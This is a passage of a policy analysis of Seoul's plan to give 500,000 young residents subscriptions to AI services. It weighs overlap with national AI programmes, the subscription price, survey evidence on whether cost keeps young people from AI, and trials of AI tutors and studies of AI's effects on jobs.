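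If the national government already refunds part of a commuter's transport fares, a city refund on the same fares overlaps directly. The AI programme would overlap in this way only if the national government gave young people in Seoul a similar AI service in 2027, or paid for one.

The national government is spending heavily on AI. Jun (2026), in *AI, new growth engines, youth welfare, regions to receive big boost*, reported in August that the Democratic Party and the government had agreed to make AI and support for young people priorities in the 2027 national budget. President Lee presented that budget on 2 November. According to Stan (2026), in *‘We will invest 21.3 trillion won’*, it included 21.3 trillion won for AI, semiconductors and data centres, nearly twice the 2026 amount. A further 4.7 trillion won would go to advanced AI projects, including a Korean model that Lee wants to reach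 world-leading performance.

Little of this would give young people AI subscriptions next year. Data centres and chip research help companies build and run AI, which may make it cheaper or better later. The closest match to Seoul's plan is a promise to expand AI education for students, job seekers and workers. This overlaps with the training half of the Youth AI Growth Right, especially the beginners' lessons on writing questions and checking answers. The city could reduce the overlap by sending participants to national courses where they exist and paying only for what those courses leave out.

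The National Assembly passed the national budget on 2 December, after adding 10.3 trillion won to some items and cutting 6.2 trillion from others. In *2027 budget of KRW 825T approved, targets help in everyday living*, Oh Jung Eun (2026) describes the additions as a response to rising prices, high interest rates and inequality. The Assembly gave 2.9 trillion won to job creation, consumer finance and housing stability. These measures may reach many of the same people as Seoul's programme, but help with a loan or a job and access to an AI tool are not substitutes for each other.

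The duplication argument is stronger when applied to what the national government may offer later. As a presidential candidate in April 2025, Lee promised "AI for Everyone", a project to give all citizens free use of advanced AI. If the government turns its planned Korean model into a free public service, Seoul would be paying foreign companies for something residents could get from the state. The Democratic Party would then have a reason to prefer its own president's scheme.

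But this would justify ending Seoul's programme when the national service opens, or signing contracts short enough to allow that. It does not show that a one-year programme starting in 2027 would be wasteful. A national model would also have to be good enough at coding and at work with AI agents to replace what the city wants to buy. A young person who already has a free chatbot gains little from a second one, but a service that can build a working app may still be worth paying for. For now, the overlap with national plans looks partial for training and mostly hypothetical for subscriptions.

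The council has used this argument against Oh before. In June 2021 one of its committees removed all the money for Seoul Learn, then a new education platform, from a supplementary budget. Lim reported in *Seoul City-Council Clash, Oh Se-hoon Cuts 'Seoul Run' Supplementary Budget* that members dismissed it as simple video lectures and said it overlapped with existing platforms. The platform opened that August after the council restored part of the money, and it is still running. This shows that a Democratic majority can object to one of Oh's schemes in committee and still let it begin, though the platform's survival does not prove the 2021 critics wrong about the overlap.

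Park's wish to put vulnerable groups first may be a bigger problem for the AI programme than duplication. The October plan gives disadvantaged applicants priority, but it keeps all 500,000 places, and many would probably go to people who are neither poor nor disabled. If the council applied this principle strictly, it could fund only the places for priority groups. That would also weaken the complaint about numbers, because the city could count the residents in the age group who belong to each priority group. Oh would lose the wide reach he promised in May, and the city might lose some of its bargaining power with the AI companies.

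### How far the October plan meets the objections

The city met one of the majority's requests by bringing back a fuller plan with the main budget. The plan addresses some of the majority's complaints more than others.

| Complaint in September | Change by the end of October | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Prior consultation unfinished | No announced result | The ministry's decision |
| No adequate basis for 500,000 places | The same number | An estimate of how many people need a place |
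| Survey of demand too late | Survey results available before the new request | An explanation of how the results shaped the number |
| Eligibility unclear | A list of disadvantaged groups with first call on places | A rule for choosing among everyone else |
| Delivery unclear | Training by level, tasks, coordinators and help with accounts | A signed contract and limits on use |

The complaint about the survey mostly no longer holds, and the one about eligibility is much weaker than it was. The city cannot fully settle delivery until it has a contract, and the companies may not sign one until the council has approved the money. The city may therefore be unable to give the majority final terms before the vote. The majority could reasonably ask for a minimum standard instead, such as the smallest monthly allowance the city would accept.

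The city can deal with the number of places and the ministry consultation without the AI companies. It could publish how it calculated the figure of 500,000 or choose a smaller number it can defend, and it could state whether the ministry has agreed. 김 reported that Oh said on 29 October that he would accept well-founded criticism while trying to get his draft through unchanged. He would give up the least by accepting criticism on these two points.

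The Democratic majority could also approve money for the priority groups alone, or approve more and ask the city not to spend any of it before the ministry agrees. It could easily defend rejecting the whole programme again if the city had neither finished the consultation nor explained the number. If the city had done both, the majority would need a new reason, such as the price or doubts about whether subscriptions help.

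## What the subscriptions would cost

Seoul has no contract for the Youth AI Growth Right, so the price is unknown. The only public figure is $2.50 a person. According to Oh, OpenAI and Google agreed to that price before the council's September cut and have since withdrawn it. The 26.6 billion won in the draft budget roughly matches the cost at the old price and leaves little room for a higher one.

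### Oh's account of the talks

On 20 July, Oh said that talks with Google and other global AI companies would soon finish, iNews24 reported. By his account, the talks ended at a price far lower than the city had imagined. After the council removed the money, the companies told the city that they could not offer the same price even if the 2027 budget passed. Oh said on 27 October that the subscriptions might now cost more and that the talks were not going the way the city wanted. Two days later, Kim reported, he admitted that asking for the money again with no guarantee of a deal was a heavy burden.

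Oh attributes the trouble to lost trust. He said the companies had expected a sale but got only the exposure of a trade secret. This is plausible, because other large customers who learn of a discount can ask for it too. But Oh himself gave the figure to an audience at City Hall on 27 October and to reporters on 29 October, while he was still trying to win the companies back.

News reports of Oh's remarks don't quote OpenAI or Google, and neither company appears to have confirmed the price, the agreement or the withdrawal. Oh also gains politically if the old terms look like a bargain that the council lost. But he risked a public denial by naming two large companies and an exact price, and none seems to have come.

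Oh did not say what period the $2.50 covers. Park notes that local reports treated it as a monthly rate, which fits the budget better than a yearly one. At about 1,333 won to the dollar, $2.50 a year for 500,000 people would total only 1.7 billion won. That would leave about 25 billion won for training and administration, which is hard to believe for a programme built around subscriptions.

The August request supports the same conclusion. It was for 5.625 billion won, or 11,250 won a person, which is exactly three months at $2.50 a month if a dollar is worth 1,500 won. Lee used the same exchange rate in June, equating 21,000 won with $14, and the city planned to start in October, three months before the end of the budget year. The city has not announced this breakdown, so this is an inference. If it is right, the August request included no money for training.

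### How far 26.6 billion won goes

At $2.50 a month, subscriptions for 500,000 people would cost $15 million a year, or about 20 billion won. That leaves about 6.6 billion won, or 13,200 won per person, for courses, coordinators, visiting teachers and administration.

The whole 26.6 billion won comes to 53,200 won a person for the year, or about $3.33 a month. That is the most the city could pay per subscription and still cover everyone, and it would leave nothing for training. A price rise of one third would use up the entire budget.

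| Monthly price per person | Cost of a year for 500,000 people | People covered if all 26.6 billion won buys subscriptions | People covered if 6.6 billion won is kept for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.50 | 20 billion won | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| $3 | 24 billion won | 500,000 | about 417,000 |
| $5 | 40 billion won | about 333,000 | about 250,000 |
| $20 | 160 billion won | about 83,000 | about 62,500 |

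The price in the $20 row is close to what an individual pays for a standard subscription. Without a discount, the budget would pay for about a sixth of the people Oh has promised to cover.

The exchange rate would also affect the cost if the companies charge in dollars. At $2.50, each 100-won rise in the price of a dollar would add 1.5 billion won to the yearly cost. At the summer's rate of 1,500 won, the subscriptions would cost 22.5 billion won and leave 4.1 billion for everything else.

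If the companies insist on a higher price, the city could reduce the number of places, shorten the subscription, accept a weaker product or ask for more money in a supplementary budget. At $5 a month, for example, 20 billion won would pay for six months of subscriptions for all 500,000 people. A weaker product would be the easiest change to make quietly, because the city would still keep its promise of one year for 500,000 people. Council members should therefore ask about the product as well as the price, so they know what they are voting for.

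### Whether the price had no precedent

On 29 October Oh described $2.50 as an exceptional price with no international precedent. Taken literally, this is wrong. OpenAI had already supplied ChatGPT Enterprise, its product for large organisations, to US federal agencies for $1 a year, according to 장 (2026) in *1달러에 美정부 뚫은 오픈AI…100만명 확보하자 '사용량 과금' 전환, 왜*. More than a million government employees now have access to ChatGPT. Google and Anthropic, which makes Claude, also signed very cheap agreements with the General Services Administration, the US government's purchasing agency.

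Google offered an even lower price in Korea itself. 최 (2026) reported in *오픈AI '청소년' vs 구글 '대학생'⋯AI 격전지 된 교실* that on 23 August Google began giving university and graduate students aged 18 or over a free year of Google AI Plus, which normally costs 11,000 won a month and has higher usage limits than the free version. Students could instead take the more powerful AI Pro plan for 7,300 won a month, down from 29,000, for up to four years.

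These offers differ from what Seoul wanted to buy. The American agreement covers staff at work, and an agency that builds its procedures around ChatGPT may become a large paying customer. Google's offer covers only students, while Seoul's plan would also include job seekers, freelancers and people who never went to university. Oh's claim might still hold if it were made much narrower, covering only cities that buy accounts for their residents in general.

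Whether $2.50 was a good price also depends on the product, which Oh has not named. The price equals about 3,333 won a month, or 30% of the normal price of AI Plus and 11% of the price of AI Pro. If Google had offered Seoul AI Plus, the city would have paid for a plan that many of its students could already get for free. For AI Pro, the city would have paid less than half the student price, which was already heavily reduced. The August request specified coding and agent tools, which suggests, but does not confirm, that the product was one of the better plans.

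장's article, published on 11 September, the day Seoul's council voted, reported that OpenAI was moving another government from a fixed $1 price to charges based on use. OpenAI, one of the two companies, might therefore have become less generous to Seoul for reasons unconnected with the council. The council may still be partly responsible, because a signed contract would have protected the city for as long as it ran.

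### A national purchase for students

On 6 December, while the budget committee was midway through its review, the education ministry announced a similar purchase. From March 2027, it will help universities give undergraduates and graduate students free access to paid AI services, according to The Korea Times' *Gov't to provide free access to paid versions of generative AI services* (2026). The ministry will contribute about 20 billion won next year, and the universities will pay part of the cost. In a ministry survey, 167 universities expressed interest.

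The universities would buy the subscriptions together. 안 (2026) explained in *내년 3월부터 대학생 생성형 AI 공동구독…미래대응기금 200억 투입* that suppliers dominate the market for foreign AI subscriptions, and that a consortium of many universities can use its size to bargain. Oh gives the same reason for buying through the city.

At $2.50 a month per subscription, the ministry's 20 billion won would pay for roughly 600,000 students from March to December, before counting the universities' own contributions. The ministry has not announced a price, and if it pays more, it will have to either reach fewer students or rely on universities to contribute more. It also plans larger subsidies for institutions with limited resources, such as small private universities outside the capital region, so universities in Seoul may have to pay a larger share.

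This creates an overlap that did not exist when Seoul wrote its plan. A 22-year-old student could receive one AI subscription from a university and another from the city, both paid for with public money. Park Yu-jin wants the budget committee to cut this kind of duplication.

The overlap could also help the city with its price problem. If universities cover half of the 500,000 people Seoul has in mind, the city could leave those students out and pay up to $5 a month for each of the other 250,000, with 6.6 billion won still available for training. It could also ask to buy through the consortium, or at least on the same terms. Otherwise two public bodies will bargain separately with the same few companies, and each will probably get a worse deal than they could together.

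### Credits instead of subscriptions

The city already buys AI access in a different way for the 1,000 learners on Seoul Learn AI. Each learner gets 10,000 credits a month to spend on any of nine services through a single website: ChatGPT, Perplexity, Gemini, Claude, Llama, Mistral, Qwen, Grok and the Korean service Upstage. Asia Business Daily values those credits at 20,000 won, or 2 won each.

| Task | Credits | Value |
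|---|---|---|
| Ordinary exchange with an AI | 1 to 10 | 2 to 20 won |
| Exchange with an attached file | 40 to 50 | 80 to 100 won |
| Making an image | 100 to 300 | 200 to 600 won |

At 20,000 won a month, subscriptions for 500,000 people would cost 120 billion won a year, about four and a half times the Youth AI Growth Right's entire budget. The $2.50 deal looks very cheap by comparison. For the same price, 3,333 won, a Seoul Learn member gets about 1,670 credits, enough for at least 160 ordinary exchanges but only 33 to 41 exchanges with an attached file.

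But the 120 billion won is a ceiling, which the city would reach only if everyone used every credit every month and it got no discount for an order 500 times larger. If the city paid only for the credits people used, and they used a sixth of their allowance on average, the bill would fall to 20 billion won, the same as for subscriptions at $2.50.

Many people who sign up for something free hardly use it, so with a fixed price per person, the city would pay for idle accounts. If only 40% of the 500,000 were active, the city would in effect pay $6.25 a month for each active user. Paying by use would avoid this waste but make the bill harder to predict, and a few people running AI agents all day could use up a large share of the money. The city would need a monthly limit for each person, as Seoul Learn AI has.

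Credits also let people use different companies' models, for example one to write code and another to check a translation, and they let the city drop a supplier without closing anyone's account. But a beginner who watches the balance fall may stop experimenting, even though the programme is meant to encourage practice.

A mix of credits and full subscriptions might suit the programme better than either alone. The city could give everyone a small allowance of credits and reserve subscriptions for people who regularly reach the limit, such as those building an app. Use by 1,000 Seoul Learn members since the summer could show how large the allowance should be. Those members are unlikely to be typical, though, because the city chose them in order of application from people who had completed ethics training and a skills test.

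### What the companies gain from a discount

A deep discount can make commercial sense for OpenAI and Google even if they earn little in the first year. People aged 19 to 29 have decades of spending ahead of them, and many will soon influence what their employers buy. According to 최, OpenAI's service for teenagers and Google's student offer share a strategy of making AI an everyday part of study. AI companies take the same approach with start-ups, offering free credits and discounts to turn them into long-term customers, 이데일리 reported in July.

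If one in ten of Seoul's 500,000 subscribers kept the service after the free year and paid $20 a month, they would bring in $12 million a year. That is nearly as much as the $15 million the city would pay to cover everyone for the free year at $2.50 a month each.

The companies could also lose revenue, because some recipients already pay for a subscription that the city's free one would replace. At $2.50 each, the city would pay $1.25 million a month, the same as 62,500 people paying $20 each. So if more than one in eight recipients would otherwise have paid full price, the companies would earn less with the programme than without it, at least during the free year. They would have good reason to ask for a higher price or a more limited product, or for a rule that excludes current customers, which would also suit the city.

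### After the free year

The city has not said what subscribers should do when their year ends. Unless it renews the programme, they would have to pay for the service themselves or return to a free version. Those who cannot afford to pay would lose the better tools after learning to rely on them, and the gap in access that Oh wants to close would reopen.

The American agreement shows how a supplier can change its terms once people depend on its product. From 1 October 2026 until the end of 2028, agencies pay by the number of tokens, the small pieces of text AI companies use to measure usage. 장 reports that they pay half the commercial rate, with no minimum order and without OpenAI's usual $15 monthly licence fee. The terms are still generous, but the bill now grows with use, and habits and office procedures formed over months may make it costly for agencies to switch to a rival.

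A young person can change services more easily than a government department can, but a year of saved conversations, files and half-built projects is a reason to stay. The city would also face pressure to renew, because ending the programme would take a benefit away from half a million voters. Renewing it at $2.50 would cost another 20 billion won a year, and the companies would know how awkward it would be for the city to refuse.

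To protect itself, the city could fix the price of a second year before it signs, even if it does not intend to buy one. It could require suppliers to let subscribers download their work in a form other services can read, and to get users' consent before turning their accounts into paid ones. It could also split the subscriptions between suppliers so that neither assumes it will keep the contract. But smaller orders might earn smaller discounts, and the city's bargaining position is already weak.

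### Korean alternatives

A free Korean service may soon be the most obvious alternative to a foreign subscription. The national government's "AI for All" opens on 15 December 2026, the day before the council's vote, according to *SKT는 전화, 카카오는 카톡, KT는 TV…'모두의 AI' 15일 출시* (김, 2026). Three groups of companies, led by SK Telecom, Kakao and KT, will run it. Under the plan described in *Can AI be a public utility?* (Han, 2026), the services will be free and have no usage limits. At least half of the AI use on each service must come from qualifying Korean models, and at least another 30% from models made by other Korean companies.

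Each group builds on products that people already have. SK Telecom will offer AI through phone calls, text messages and an app, and plans to connect it to 83 kinds of official certificate and to hospital bookings, according to *'모두의 AI' 본게임 시작…SKT·KT·카카오, 생활형 AI로 승부수* (안 and 정, 2026). Kakao will put its service in the messaging app KakaoTalk, and KT will extend its service to a search portal and television. The models include SK Telecom's A.X K2, Kakao's Kanana, LG's EXAONE and several from smaller firms such as Upstage.

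The case for Korean models in Seoul's programme is partly economic. At $2.50, three-quarters of the budget would go to two American companies, although Oh also defends the scheme as a way to build Seoul's own AI industry. The national scheme openly favours domestic firms, and the policy expert Pranab Baruah, quoted by Han, calls it "essentially an industrial policy". Korean options would also help the city negotiate, since it could refuse a bad offer. For everyday tasks such as booking an appointment or getting a certificate, a service connected to Korean public offices may well be more useful than ChatGPT.

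The main argument against the Korean services is that they have not yet been shown to match the foreign ones at coding and agent work. Segye Ilbo reported in September that the national scheme's success would depend on how well it competed with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

The government is supplying 512 specialised chips in 2026, which should be enough to handle brief questions. In *'AI for everyone' gov't initiative faces feasibility questions*, Nam (2026) estimated that 256 of these chips could serve about 18.4 million people a day. The estimate assumes a medium-sized model, with each chip producing about 10,000 tokens a second. It also assumes that each user asks four short questions a day, that answers are 500 tokens long, and that peak demand is six times the average.

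Coding and agent work would reduce the number of people the chips could serve. A person who used 200,000 tokens a day on a software project would need as much computing as 100 of the users in Nam's estimate, so 256 chips could serve only about 184,000 such people. Nam adds that the much larger models some Korean companies are developing would reduce the number further, while smaller models may struggle with complex requests. The government plans to pay operating costs from 2027, but a free service with no limits attracts heavy users, who cost the most.

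Seoul has little reason to buy Korean services that residents will soon get free. It would make more sense to teach participants to use the free ones in the programme's courses and spend the subscription money on people whose work needs more capable services. Nobody yet knows how many young people will find the free services good enough, and the council will have one day to find out before it votes.

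## Whether cost keeps young people from AI, and whether access helps

Oh's case for the Youth AI Growth Right depends on the factual claims that the price of a subscription keeps young people from good AI tools and that having those tools improves their prospects. Even if price does exclude people, paying for subscriptions would help them little unless the tools improve their prospects. If the tools help but most people who want them already have them, much of the money would replace private spending.

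Cost probably keeps some young people from using AI, but far fewer than Oh's best-known figure implies. The evidence on whether access helps is mixed, and most of it concerns people using AI in conditions quite different from those in Seoul's plan.

### Oh's six-in-ten figure

On 2 July, the day he launched the programme, Oh wrote on Facebook that six in ten university students give up subscribing to the latest AI because of the cost, 백 reported. It is unclear which survey this comes from, how many students answered it or what the question was.

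전자신문's *[ET톡] AI 사다리를 걷어차서는 안 되는 이유* (2026), an opinion column in favour of the programme, reports that cost is the main reason students give for cancelling a paid AI subscription, again without naming a survey. If Oh's figure comes from the same source, six in ten may be a share of the students who cancelled, not of all students.

It would make a large difference if the 60% covered only students who had stopped paying for AI. Suppose that 30 students in every 100 have paid for AI at some point and 15 of them have stopped. If 60% of those 15 stopped because of the cost, that is nine students in 100. Others may never have subscribed because of the price, so the full number could be higher, but such a survey would not show that it was 60.

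"Cost" is also ambiguous. A student who cannot afford 29,000 won a month might choose it, and so might one who can afford it but finds the free version good enough. Only the first lacks access in the sense that matters to Oh's argument. Until the city publishes the question and the sample, council members should give the figure very little weight.

### The city's August survey

The city's own survey is much better documented. It asked people whether they wished to take part in the programme. Of the 6,114 respondents aged 19 to 39, 3,295 (53.9%) answered "very much so" and 2,005 (32.8%) answered yes, according to 정. Another 627 (10.3%) were neutral, and only 187 (3.1%) said no. The positive answers add up to 5,300 people, or 86.7%. (The article's own total of 5,610 seems to be the count for all 6,466 respondents, which gives almost the same percentage. If so, 310 of the 352 people outside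 the age range said yes too.)

The survey found that 87% of respondents want to join the programme, but it doesn't show how many of them are kept from good AI by its cost. Someone who already pays 29,000 won a month for Google's AI Pro would also have reason to say yes, because a free equivalent would save them 348,000 won a year.

Another problem is that the survey included people in their thirties, while the programme stops at 29. Older respondents are more likely to have a salary and a job that requires AI, so their answers could have pushed the result up or down. The city could easily settle this by publishing the figure for those aged 19 to 29.

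If the survey's 6,114 respondents were chosen at random, the margin of error would be about one percentage point. But if the city advertised the survey through its youth websites and newsletters, the people who answered were probably keener on city programmes than those who didn't, and a larger sample recruited the same way would have the same bias.

Respondents also chose the kinds of support they needed, and could pick more than one. AI subscriptions were the most common choice, picked by 4,645 people (71.8% of all respondents), followed by training in how to use AI with 3,317 (51.3%), recognised AI qualifications with 2,313 (35.8%) and ready-made prompts for particular situations with 2,253 (about 35%). If 5,610 people did want to join, at least 965 of them (about one in six) did not list a subscription among their needs, and may be interested mainly in the courses.

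Answers like these depend a great deal on the question. In another survey of young people, reported by 신 and 양 (2026), in *[AI시대 청년일자리]⑭청년 53.8% "근로단축·고용 유지 기대"… 86.4% "교육 희망*, 86.4% wanted training to help them cope with the threat AI poses to their jobs, compared with the 51.3% who picked training from the city's list. The two samples may also differ.

Researchers testing Oh's claim would ask people whether they pay for AI now, how often they reach the limits of a free account and what they could not finish as a result. They would then offer them a subscription at several prices. This would identify people who are priced out because they would pay 3,000 won but not 11,000, which offering only a free subscription cannot do.

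### Who pays for AI in South Korea

AI use has grown so fast that older surveys are a poor guide to current use. In 2024, 24.0% of South Koreans had tried generative AI, according to an official panel survey of 4,420 daily internet users aged 15 to 69. The number paying for it had risen sevenfold in a year (fnnews' *1 in 4 Citizens Use Generative AI, Paid Users Increase 7-Fold* (2025)). By the second quarter of 2026, Microsoft put the country's usage rate at 40.6%, as reported in *한국 AI 이용률 40.6%…확산은 어떻게 학습 기회가 되는가* (윤, 2026). The two estimates use different methods, so they can't show exactly how much use rose.

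Surveys of paying users differ widely. One in October 2026 by a marketing company in the SK Group found that about one in four respondents had a paid subscription, and that subscribers spent an average of 36,000 won a month (이데일리's *생성형 AI 유료 구독, 월평균 3만6000원 쓴다”…40대 지출 '최대'* (2026)). That is about three and a half hours' work at the 2026 minimum wage of 10,320 won an hour. People in their forties spent the most, which may be because cost holds young people back or, more simply, because people in mid-career have more uses for AI at work.

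안 and 최 (2026), in *[아이!써치] ②소비자 64% "생성형 AI, 답변 부정확"⋯결제는 '月 2만원 미만' 최다*, reported that 42% of 802 adults surveyed in the same month were paying for generative AI. The sample came from an online panel, whose members may use more digital services than other people. The survey is still useful because it covered both current spending and the most people would spend in future.

| Monthly amount | Spend this now | Would spend at most this |
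|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 58% | 36% |
| Under 20,000 won | 20% | 38% |
| 20,000 to 50,000 won | 16% | 16% |
| 50,000 to 100,000 won | 4% | 6% |
| 100,000 to 200,000 won | 1% | 2% |
| 200,000 won or more | 1% | 1% |

Since 58% pay nothing and only 36% are unwilling to pay anything, at least 22% of these adults pay nothing now but would pay something. They are the people most likely to be deterred by price, and they might subscribe if it were low enough. Almost all the extra willingness to pay is for amounts below 20,000 won a month, while a standard individual subscription costs about $20, or nearly 27,000 won.

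The estimate could be too low or too high. Some of the 36% may refuse because they have no money to spare, and some of the 22% may just not have got round to subscribing, since Google AI Plus already costs only 11,000 won. Young people may also differ from adults in general. But one in five is still far below Oh's six in ten. If 58% of students paid nothing, as in this sample, Oh's figure would be too high even if cost were the only reason for not subscribing.

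The respondents' most common complaint about AI was wrong answers, named by 64%, followed by security and privacy (53%), cost (51%) and difficulty of use (30%). A city subscription would deal with the cost. Training might help by teaching people to check AI's answers and by making it easier to use.

In a February 2025 poll of 1,000 adults, people in their twenties and thirties wanted generative AI more than any other new subscription product, according to Yonhap's *Generative AI most desired new subscription service among 20s, 30s* (2025). In the same poll, 94.8% of respondents had used some kind of subscription service. Many young people may therefore be choosing between AI and another subscription they already have, which is a milder form of exclusion than having no money for either.

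### The gap between rich and poor

In the same opinion column, 전자신문 reports that 7.9% of people with a monthly income of up to 2 million won use AI, compared with 55.5% of those with 5 million won or more. The column names no source for these figures, and they are probably weak evidence about poor young people, so they support Oh less strongly than they appear to.

Many South Koreans with very low incomes are retired, and older people use AI less than the young. According to the column, 45% of young people had tried generative AI in 2025. Many of them are students or job seekers who earn less than 2 million won a month, so if the survey used personal income, the lowest group's rate could be 7.9% only if most of that group were older. If it used household income, many students would count in their parents' bracket. A fair test would compare 23-year-olds from poor and rich families.

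The income figures also cover use of any AI, including free versions, so price cannot directly explain why about 92% of the lowest-income group do not use it. More likely, they see no need for it, do not know how to start or have no suitable device. If these reasons also apply to poor young people, the programme's coordinators and lessons would help them more than the subscription.

Students now have more ways to get paid AI without paying for it themselves. In November 2026 the education ministry asked 326 universities and colleges what they provide, and 203 replied. Of those, 146 already paid for student AI subscriptions, spending an average of 133 million won each, as 홍 (2026) reported in *3월부터 대학생은 AI 공짜... 정부, 구독료 200억원 지원*. Even if none of the institutions that did not reply pay for subscriptions, that is 45% of the total. At 11,000 won a month, 133 million won would buy a year of access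 for only about 1,000 students, and many universities have ten or twenty times as many.

Support was largest at national and public universities and smallest at two-year colleges, and universities in the capital region spent more than those elsewhere. These differences are some evidence for Oh's worry about unequal starting points, because a student's access can depend on which institution they attend. But they also suggest that university students in Seoul get more support than most.

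The ministry's joint purchase should narrow the gap further from March 2027, but it leaves out distance-learning universities, colleges without accreditation and those the authorities class as close to financial failure. It also does not cover graduates looking for work or people who never went to university.

Free services have been improving too. In August 2026, students could get a free year of Google AI Plus, and the national government's free "AI for All" opens to everyone on 15 December. By the spring, the young people in Seoul with the strongest case for a city subscription will probably be non-students on low incomes whose work needs more than a free account allows, such as a job seeker building software with an AI agent. Nobody has counted them, but there are almost certainly fewer than 500,000.

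People who have a paid AI subscription also may not use it to advance their careers. Michigan Public's *What do you actually get when you pay for AI?* (2026) opens with Kirby Plessas, an American who has two AI subscriptions and uses chatbots outside work to plan family parties and adjust cocktail recipes. A city would struggle to justify paying for such uses as employment policy.

### Three trials of AI tutors

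Randomized trials are the best way to find out whether access to AI helps people because they assign access at random, so the groups should otherwise be alike on average. Three trials reported in 2026 tested AI tutors, programs that explain material and respond to a student's questions, and their results differ sharply.

*Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (Google DeepMind, 2026) reported that pupils who used Google's Gemini tutor for eight weeks in teacher-led lessons improved their maths scores by 0.26 standard deviations compared with other pupils. That gain would move a pupil from the middle of the class to ahead of about 60% of it, and is more than pupils there typically gain in a year. The stronger students gained most.

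*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) studied 18 middle schools in Tennessee that used Khan Academy, an online learning platform, with an AI tutor. The gains were small and similar to those from Khan Academy without the tutor. Students rarely used the tutor, so the trial is better evidence about how people respond to an optional AI tool than about what the tool could do for someone who used it every day.

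The third trial, reported in *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (Liu and colleagues, 2026), involved 30 instructors at an American university. Access to the tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations compared with sections of the same course without it, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 36th percentile.

One possible explanation is that students let the tutor do work they needed to do themselves. A committee at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) warned in August 2026 that students who turn to AI at every difficulty do less of their own thinking and may then overestimate how much they have understood, as 정승필 (2026) reported in *AI 쓰는 대학생 늘자⋯학계 "과제·평가 방식 바꿔야"*. In a 2025 survey by the Korea Research Institute for Vocational Education and Training, 76.4% of 726 Korean students who had used AI wanted to use it for study or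 work, while more than 60% thought it could damage literacy. The committee's warning and the students' fears do not measure harm, but the American trial gives some reason to take them seriously.

Seoul's programme would differ from all three trials because subscribers would decide what to use ChatGPT for, whereas a tutor in a course has a fixed subject and usually a right answer to work towards. Two of the trials also involved schoolchildren. Seoul's participants would be adults who had applied for a place, so they might well use the tool more than the pupils in Tennessee did.

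The tests also measured what students had learned, whereas an employer may care about what an applicant can produce with AI's help. A good sales report built with an agent is valuable even if the applicant could not have built it alone, so the fall in university grades is a less direct warning for job seekers than for students. The grades still matter for job seekers because they face interviews, and a worker who cannot tell when the AI is wrong is a risk to an employer.

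The trials are most relevant to how Seoul should run the programme. The largest gain came where teachers led the work, and the Tennessee pupils mostly didn't use an optional tutor. The city's plan includes a lot of training but requires only an ethics course, one session a quarter and one task a year. Participants who do the minimum will resemble the pupils in Tennessee much more than those in Sierra Leone. If stronger students gain most from AI in Seoul too, giving everyone the same tool could widen the skill gaps Oh wants to reduce.

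### AI and young people's jobs

Entry-level jobs have declined in the Korean industries where AI is most useful. According to the Bank of Korea's *AI 확산과 청년고용 위축* (2025), which used pension records, the number of jobs held by people aged 15 to 29 fell by 211,000 between July 2022 and July 2025. Of those losses, 208,000 were in industries with high exposure to AI, meaning that AI could do or assist with much of the work. People in their fifties gained 209,000 jobs over the same period, including 146,000 in highly exposed industries. The bank's explanation is that AI can replace the routine, well-documented tasks firms give to beginners, but tends to support work that depends on experience.

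South Korea has fewer young people every year, which would reduce the number of jobs they hold even without AI, but that does not explain why the losses were so concentrated. Software firms also hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back, which may account for part of the pattern. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) tried to rule out such causes in the United States by comparing workers within the same firms. They reported a relative fall of 13% in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. In December 2026, 이데일리 reported a survey in which 44% of Korean firms that use AI said its spread had reduced their hiring of new recruits.

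These findings partly support Oh's argument, because a small advantage over other applicants matters more when there are fewer jobs, and AI skill may be such an advantage. But the findings also weaken the argument, since a firm that has stopped hiring juniors because AI does their work has no obvious reason to start again when applicants have access to ChatGPT.

Employers seem to value AI skills when they choose between candidates. The column in 전자신문 cites a Google Korea report in which the ability to use AI tools ranked first among the essential skills companies look for, at 35%. Better evidence comes from an experiment in *AI Skills Improve Job Prospects* (Stephany, Teutloff and Leone, 2026), in which 1,700 recruiters in Britain and the United States compared pairs of invented CVs. Adding AI skills raised a candidate's chance of an interview by about 8 to 15 percentage points for jobs as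 an office assistant, graphic designer or software engineer. For office assistants, AI skills did most to make up for being older or having less education, and a formal certificate helped further.

That result suggests the digital badges Seoul plans to award might help applicants, at least for office work. But the recruiters judged a line on a CV, and the experiment did not test whether a year's subscription gives anyone skills worth listing. An interview is also only one step towards a job, and Korean recruiters may judge differently from British and American ones.

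Evidence on pay is less encouraging. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations to records of their earnings and hours. It found no significant effect of chatbots on either, and its estimates were precise enough to rule out all but very small average effects. The surveys date from 2023 and 2024, when AI could do far less than it can now and agents were barely usable. People who already have jobs may also gain less than people trying to find one. Still, the study is a warning that a tool can be popular and save time without raising pay.

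### When every applicant has the tool

The recruiters in the CV experiment compared a candidate who had AI skills with one who did not. The 8 to 15 points are therefore an advantage over someone without those skills, and it would disappear if both candidates had them. The city cannot multiply the points by 500,000 to estimate how many more people would find work.

Suppose 100 people apply for 20 posts. Forty of them pay for AI and each has a 26% chance of being hired, while the other 60 each have a 16% chance, so each group gets about ten posts. If the city gives everyone the same tools and this removes the whole difference, there are still only 20 posts, so each applicant's chance becomes 20%. The 60 who didn't pay gain four percentage points each, and the 40 who did lose six.

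By Oh's standard of fairness this is a success, because parents' money no longer affects the result. But it would be misleading to tell the 60 that they had gained the full ten-point advantage the others once had. A badge held by half a million people would similarly lose value unless it recorded how well each person had done.

Limiting the subscriptions to young people in Seoul makes it harder to judge whether the plan is fair, because they compete for jobs with people over 29 and with people from Incheon, Gyeonggi Province around the capital and the rest of the country. Participants would probably get some jobs that would otherwise have gone to applicants who are no richer than they are. The mayor of Seoul may reasonably put the city's residents first, but the national government has less reason to welcome gains for them that leave other applicants worse off.

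The number of posts could grow. If beginners with AI can do work that used to take someone with three years' experience, firms may hire more of them, and some participants may start their own businesses. Oh's growth argument depends on effects like these, which are plausible, but the Korean data so far point towards fewer junior posts.

Access to AI may also affect students' grades before they apply for jobs. According to 정승필, Korean researchers working for the education ministry have proposed that universities specify how much AI students may use in each assignment and reduce the effect of unequal AI access on grades. If better AI produces better coursework, students who can pay for it already have an advantage. Wider access would reduce that advantage, and so would oral exams and in-class work, which cost the city nothing.

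### A trial Seoul could run

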